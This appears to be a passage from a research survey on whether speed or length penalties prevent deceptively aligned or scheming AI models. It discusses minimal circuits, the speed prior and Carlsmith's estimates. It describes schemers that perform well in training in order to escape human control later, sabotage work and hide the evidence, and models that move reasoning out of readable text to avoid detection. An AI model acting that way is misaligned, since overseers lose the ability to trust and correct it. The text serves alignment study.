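Pope thinks a system can keep teaching itself only while it can tell its better outputs from its worse ones, and that in most fields it will eventually lose this ability and need new data from the outside world. Byrnes replies that people's judgement improves as they think, even without a source of correct answers, and that good judgement also helps them choose which experiments are worth doing. If AI systems can improve their judgement in the same way, open-ended learning could spread to fields such as economics and law. Otherwise, their progress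 there will depend on how quickly they can test their ideas in the real world.

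## Penalising running time to keep inner optimizers from forming

Some alignment researchers have proposed using the inefficiency of inner optimizers, or mesa-optimizers, as a safeguard. These optimizers spend computation comparing options, while a more direct solution produces an answer without doing so. Selecting models for speed might therefore keep inner optimizers from forming. But the theory has counterexamples, and ordinary training hardly rewards speed.

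The main worry is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model does well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Such a model must work out what its developers want and keep checking whether it is still in training. *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022) argues that this reasoning takes computation, so a training process that favours fast programs may reject deceptive ones.

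### When it pays to search at run time

Whether training produces an inner optimizer depends partly on the task. Hubinger and colleagues give tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that doesn't need one, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Chess has too many positions for a few simple rules to cover, so the strongest programs search for a move at each turn.

Their model of this trade-off measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of possible behaviours still under consideration. The outer algorithm can supply P bits in total, and the environment contains N situations that each need a completely different behaviour. If the outer algorithm tunes the behaviour for every situation, each one gets P/N bits. It can instead spend f(x) bits on building a search that supplies x bits in any situation. Each situation then gets:

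(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and a 10-bit search takes 200 bits to build. In an environment with one situation, tuning alone provides 1,000 bits, and adding the search reduces this to 810. With 100 situations, tuning alone provides 10 bits for each, and adding the search raises this to 18. The search increases the total for each situation whenever N, the number of situations, is greater than f(x)/x, which is 20 in this example. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that rests on many simplifying assumptions.

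Pressure towards short programs also favours search. A program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze, so training could produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze. Memory helps too, because a model can save intermediate results and continue searching later. But gradient descent has to build the search through small improvements, which is difficult if a partial search algorithm is useless. Developers can reduce the need for an inner search by training on narrow tasks or by writing a search into the system themselves.

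A penalty on running time tends to make the outer algorithm do more of the work in advance and store the results as rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conjectured that neither the smallest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest serial steps can be a mesa-optimizer.

### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

The conjecture came from Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018), which asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an agent that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own goals. A circuit of logic gates without loops uses each gate once per input, so the number of gates measures how much computation the circuit does.

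Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit for a task could not contain a daemon. Suppose part of a circuit works out whether it should make good predictions and always concludes that it should. An engineer could replace that part with a fixed "yes" and get a smaller circuit that predicts just as well. But this argument is hard to turn into a proof, because the daemon's reasoning might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find the part to replace.

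The intuition also applies only to agents that do the task as a means to something else. A commenter pointed out that evolution instead produced people who pursue tasty food and friends directly, which takes less computation than working out each time how to have more descendants. A small circuit might have similar goals for the same reason. Christiano agreed, but thought such agents would be easier to deal with, since developers could test them in a wider range of situations.

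Vanessa Kosoy proposed a counterexample in which the circuit has to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. To predict an intelligent opponent accurately, the smallest circuit may have to simulate one. The opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games, so during training it deliberately plays in a way that teaches us a strategy with a serious weakness. We win the training games with the circuit's help, then lose the later ones. Christiano expected any theorem to exclude problems that already have an agent built into them.

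Abram Demski assumed that a minimal circuit would store the results of a search instead of running the search. Kosoy replied that a circuit can simulate *T* steps of a program with about *T* log *T* gates, which is often far fewer than a table of answers needs. With 30-bit inputs, a table has about a billion entries, while a search of a million steps takes roughly 20 million gates, ignoring constant factors. Storing the answers saves gates only if the search takes nearly as many steps as there are possible inputs.

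### Hubinger's construction

Later in 2019, Hubinger argued against the conjecture in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, using a circuit that contains a learning algorithm. The argument has five steps:

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit that does well on all of them has to learn. For each task, this circuit searches for a good model and then runs it.
2. Suppose that on at least one task, the search finds a deceptive model.
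3. Combine all the tasks into one. A random draw at the start selects one of the original tasks, and the circuit stays with that task until the end.
4. The smallest circuit that does well on the combined task is the same circuit as before, because it has to meet the same requirement.
5. This circuit runs a deceptive model whenever the draw selects the bad task. The smallest circuit for a single task can therefore behave deceptively.

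The speed penalty keeps the whole circuit small, including its search. It fails here because the search itself will probably select whichever model is easiest to find, and that is usually not the fastest model.

Steps 3 to 5 are straightforward, so the argument depends on the assumptions in steps 1 and 2. A commenter noted that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property. The second assumption is much more speculative than the first, for which there is some evidence. The programs that Real and colleagues evolved learned by backpropagation only when they had many networks to imitate. Hubinger similarly expects a table of answers to start out smaller than a learning algorithm but to keep growing with the number of tasks, while the algorithm stays the same size.

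Another commenter doubted that the fastest program would learn at all, since it might already contain good solutions to all the tasks. People train image classifiers because they can't write them by hand, but a finished classifier runs faster than a program that has to train one first. Hubinger replied that if the task is to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, there are too many functions to store the answers, and gradient descent would be hard to beat. The commenter agreed that a table of stored answers would fail there, but still expected good direct rules to be faster than learning.

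In 2021, Christiano called Hubinger's argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer" to the original question. He still saw some hope if developers could find a competitive search method that penalises computation and never produces deception. A model trained this way might itself run an unsafe search, but people who understood the danger would trust its predictions more if it had used the safe method. Training on their judgements would then push the model towards safe search. Christiano said it was "totally unclear" whether this would work.

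### Charging for both length and time

The *speed prior* charges for a program's length and its running time separately. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2000, which, as a comment on *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out, was long before AI alignment became a field. In its simplest form, each program has a cost:

cost = length in bits + log₂(running time in steps)

A program's probability is proportional to 2^(−cost), so doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit of code. Here is a comparison of two programs that solve the same problem:

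| Program | Length | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and slow | 1,000 bits | 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion) | 1,040 |
| Long and fast | 1,100 bits | 2²⁰ steps (about a million) | 1,120 |

The slow program is 2⁸⁰ times as probable, even though it takes a million times as long to run. A millionfold speedup offsets only 20 bits of extra code, about the amount that DQNReg added to DQN.

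A logarithmic penalty on running time is a very weak deterrent to deception. If deceptive reasoning adds 1% to a model's running time, the penalty rises by only 0.014 bits, so an honest model would score worse if its goal took even one more bit to describe. A steeper penalty of one bit for every 2²⁰ steps changes the result, giving the slow program a total of about a million bits and the fast one 1,101.

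Demski argued in *Exorcizing the speed prior* (2018) that even the logarithmic penalty might be enough to keep daemons from being *more* likely than direct solutions. A brute-force search for a 50-bit answer takes up to 2⁵⁰ steps, which adds 50 bits to the program's total penalty. Writing the answer into the program adds the same amount, so the search has no advantage. Demski also assumed that a smarter search would need enough extra code to cancel out the time it saved, and called this assumption "very fake".

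A commenter gave a simple case where the speed prior fails because it penalises an efficient inner algorithm less than a stored answer. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, needs only a short program however many equations there are. Suppose the program takes 500 bits and has to find 1,000 unknowns, each of which is 0 or 1. It needs about a billion steps, which add about 30 to the penalty for a total of 530, while writing out the answer would have a penalty of at least 1,000.

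In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger doubted that any speed penalty would be enough by itself. If the penalty on running time is too large, the best program is a lookup table that memorises everything. Avoiding this requires some penalty on length, and the honest model may then lose more from its extra code than it gains from its speed. A deceptive model with memory can also work out what its developers want just once, then quickly look up the conclusion. Hubinger still thought that favouring speed would probably make AI systems somewhat safer.

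### How much computation scheming might take

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines *scheming*, a form of deceptive alignment in which a model performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith estimated a 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce scheming in goal-directed AI systems sophisticated enough to do it.

A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its goal, then keep checking whether it has a real opportunity to escape human control. These checks could take a lot of computation if developers set traps that look like opportunities. A schemer that also sabotages its work has to hide the evidence and keep its story consistent.

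Carlsmith imagined a network with 1,000 layers and up to 10,000 serial steps. If a scheming model takes ten steps to decide to perform well, that decision alone uses about 0.1% of the computation. Scheming could save some parameters, because many simple goals would lead to it, while an honest model might need a more complicated goal. But Carlsmith estimated that pointing to a concept such as honesty would take at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. On these estimates, the extra computation is proportionally larger than the saving in parameters, though Carlsmith thought both could be too small to affect training.

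The figure of 0.1% depends on how much of the network one step of reasoning needs. In a language model with 80 layers, ten steps that build on each other would take at least an eighth of the depth. Their share of the total computation could still be tiny, because most of each layer would remain free for the task. Carlsmith also pointed out that a model with memory wouldn't have to repeat the decision. Gradient descent might then keep the stored conclusion that the model should do well in training and remove the goal that had led to it.

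### What real training charges for

A transformer does the same arithmetic in every forward pass, whatever it is computing. If gradient descent removed an unnecessary search from a model, each pass would take as long as before. The number of layers limits how much serial computation a model can do, but the model isn't penalised for using more of it within that limit. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also cautions that it isn't clear how directly arguments about the speed prior apply to neural networks.

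Search still carries an indirect penalty. According to *Inner search processes are not compute efficient* (2022), a network might have 50 serial steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search uses some of that capacity, leaving less for better rules of thumb. Gradient descent should therefore avoid search unless a task has few shortcuts, as with randomly generated mazes. A commenter on the post points out that this differs from selecting the fastest program, because training keeps time and memory fixed and favours small weights.

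The post also warns that human programmers prefer short programs, which often search explicitly for whatever scores best on a simple goal. An AI system that writes code in the same style could be more dangerous than one that acts directly, even though its code is easier to read.

The Sokoban network fits the exception for tasks with few shortcuts, and it kept searching even though its training penalised time. The game deducts 0.1 points for each move and gives 10 for finishing a level. Walking in circles for ten moves therefore loses one point, but it still raises the expected score if the extra computation increases the chance of finishing by more than ten percentage points. A time penalty removes only computation whose expected benefit is smaller than the penalty.

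Developers can also penalise a language model for the length of its written reasoning, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI described doing for its Kimi k1.5 model in January 2025. Training compares several answers to the same problem. The shortest gets a bonus of 0.5 if it is correct, the longest loses 0.5, and correct answers in between get a bonus or penalty in proportion to their length. If the answers range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, an extra 100 tokens about deceiving the developers would lower the score by 0.025 before any weighting, whereas a correct answer earns 1.

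*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) doubts that such a small penalty would have much effect. It considers what would happen if DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, began every answer with a short passage of scheming. The post forecasts, without an experiment, a 75% probability that a similar amount of training would not remove the passage, even with a mild length penalty. The training method compares several attempts at each problem, so it can favour leaving out the scheming only if some attempts omit it.

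DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows no signs of scheming in its written reasoning during ordinary training, although it has plenty of room to scheme there. The post attributes this mainly to pretraining on human text, in which people working hard on mathematics problems are seldom plotting something else. Speed may also help indirectly. The same weights produce both short and long reasoning, so a model that has no room to scheme in short answers may not scheme in long ones either. Partly for these reasons, the post lowers its estimate of the chance that the first AI systems able to greatly speed up safety research will be scheming, from about 25% to 15%.

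A commenter replied with evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model use more tokens to think about its training. One experimental OpenAI model tried at great length to guess what would earn a reward, and did so more as training continued. The examples came from tests designed to tempt models into breaking rules, so they may not represent ordinary training. But they suggest that models can learn to reason this way when the penalty for length is small.

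Another weakness of length penalties is that they apply only to text. A model can avoid the penalty by doing more of its reasoning within each forward pass, where extra computation isn't penalised and people can't read it. A strong penalty could therefore make deception harder to detect without making it less likely.

### What a strong penalty would cost

A model selected for speed may learn rules that work only in training. Hubinger gives the example of a program that simulates spheres bouncing in a box. If the spheres mostly hit their neighbours during training, the fastest accurate program checks only for those collisions. With 1,000 spheres and six neighbours each, it makes 3,000 checks per step, while a program that checks every pair makes 499,500. But the faster program fails once the spheres mix. More varied training data would reduce this problem.

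Hubinger also cites *double descent*. As networks get larger, their errors on new data often fall, rise around the size at which they can just fit their training data, and then fall further. The smallest network that fits the data would therefore be near this peak in errors. However, a commenter noted that these experiments mostly vary a network's width, and a wider network can take about the same time to run on parallel hardware. Limiting depth may do less harm, since networks with different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well.

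Carlsmith suggests limiting a model's time or computation, or making it plan in readable text, but warns that some of these measures come close to using a less capable model. Moonshot AI found that its length penalty could slow early training, so it left the penalty out at first.

A strong penalty could also remove useful inner learning. TabPFN, for example, takes far longer to predict a row than a fitted decision tree. If its training tables had all been similar, a penalty on running time would have favoured fixed rules over learning from each table, and the network would have failed on new kinds of table. Where the training tasks vary too much for fixed rules, inner learning would remain despite the penalty, and so would the risk that Hubinger described.
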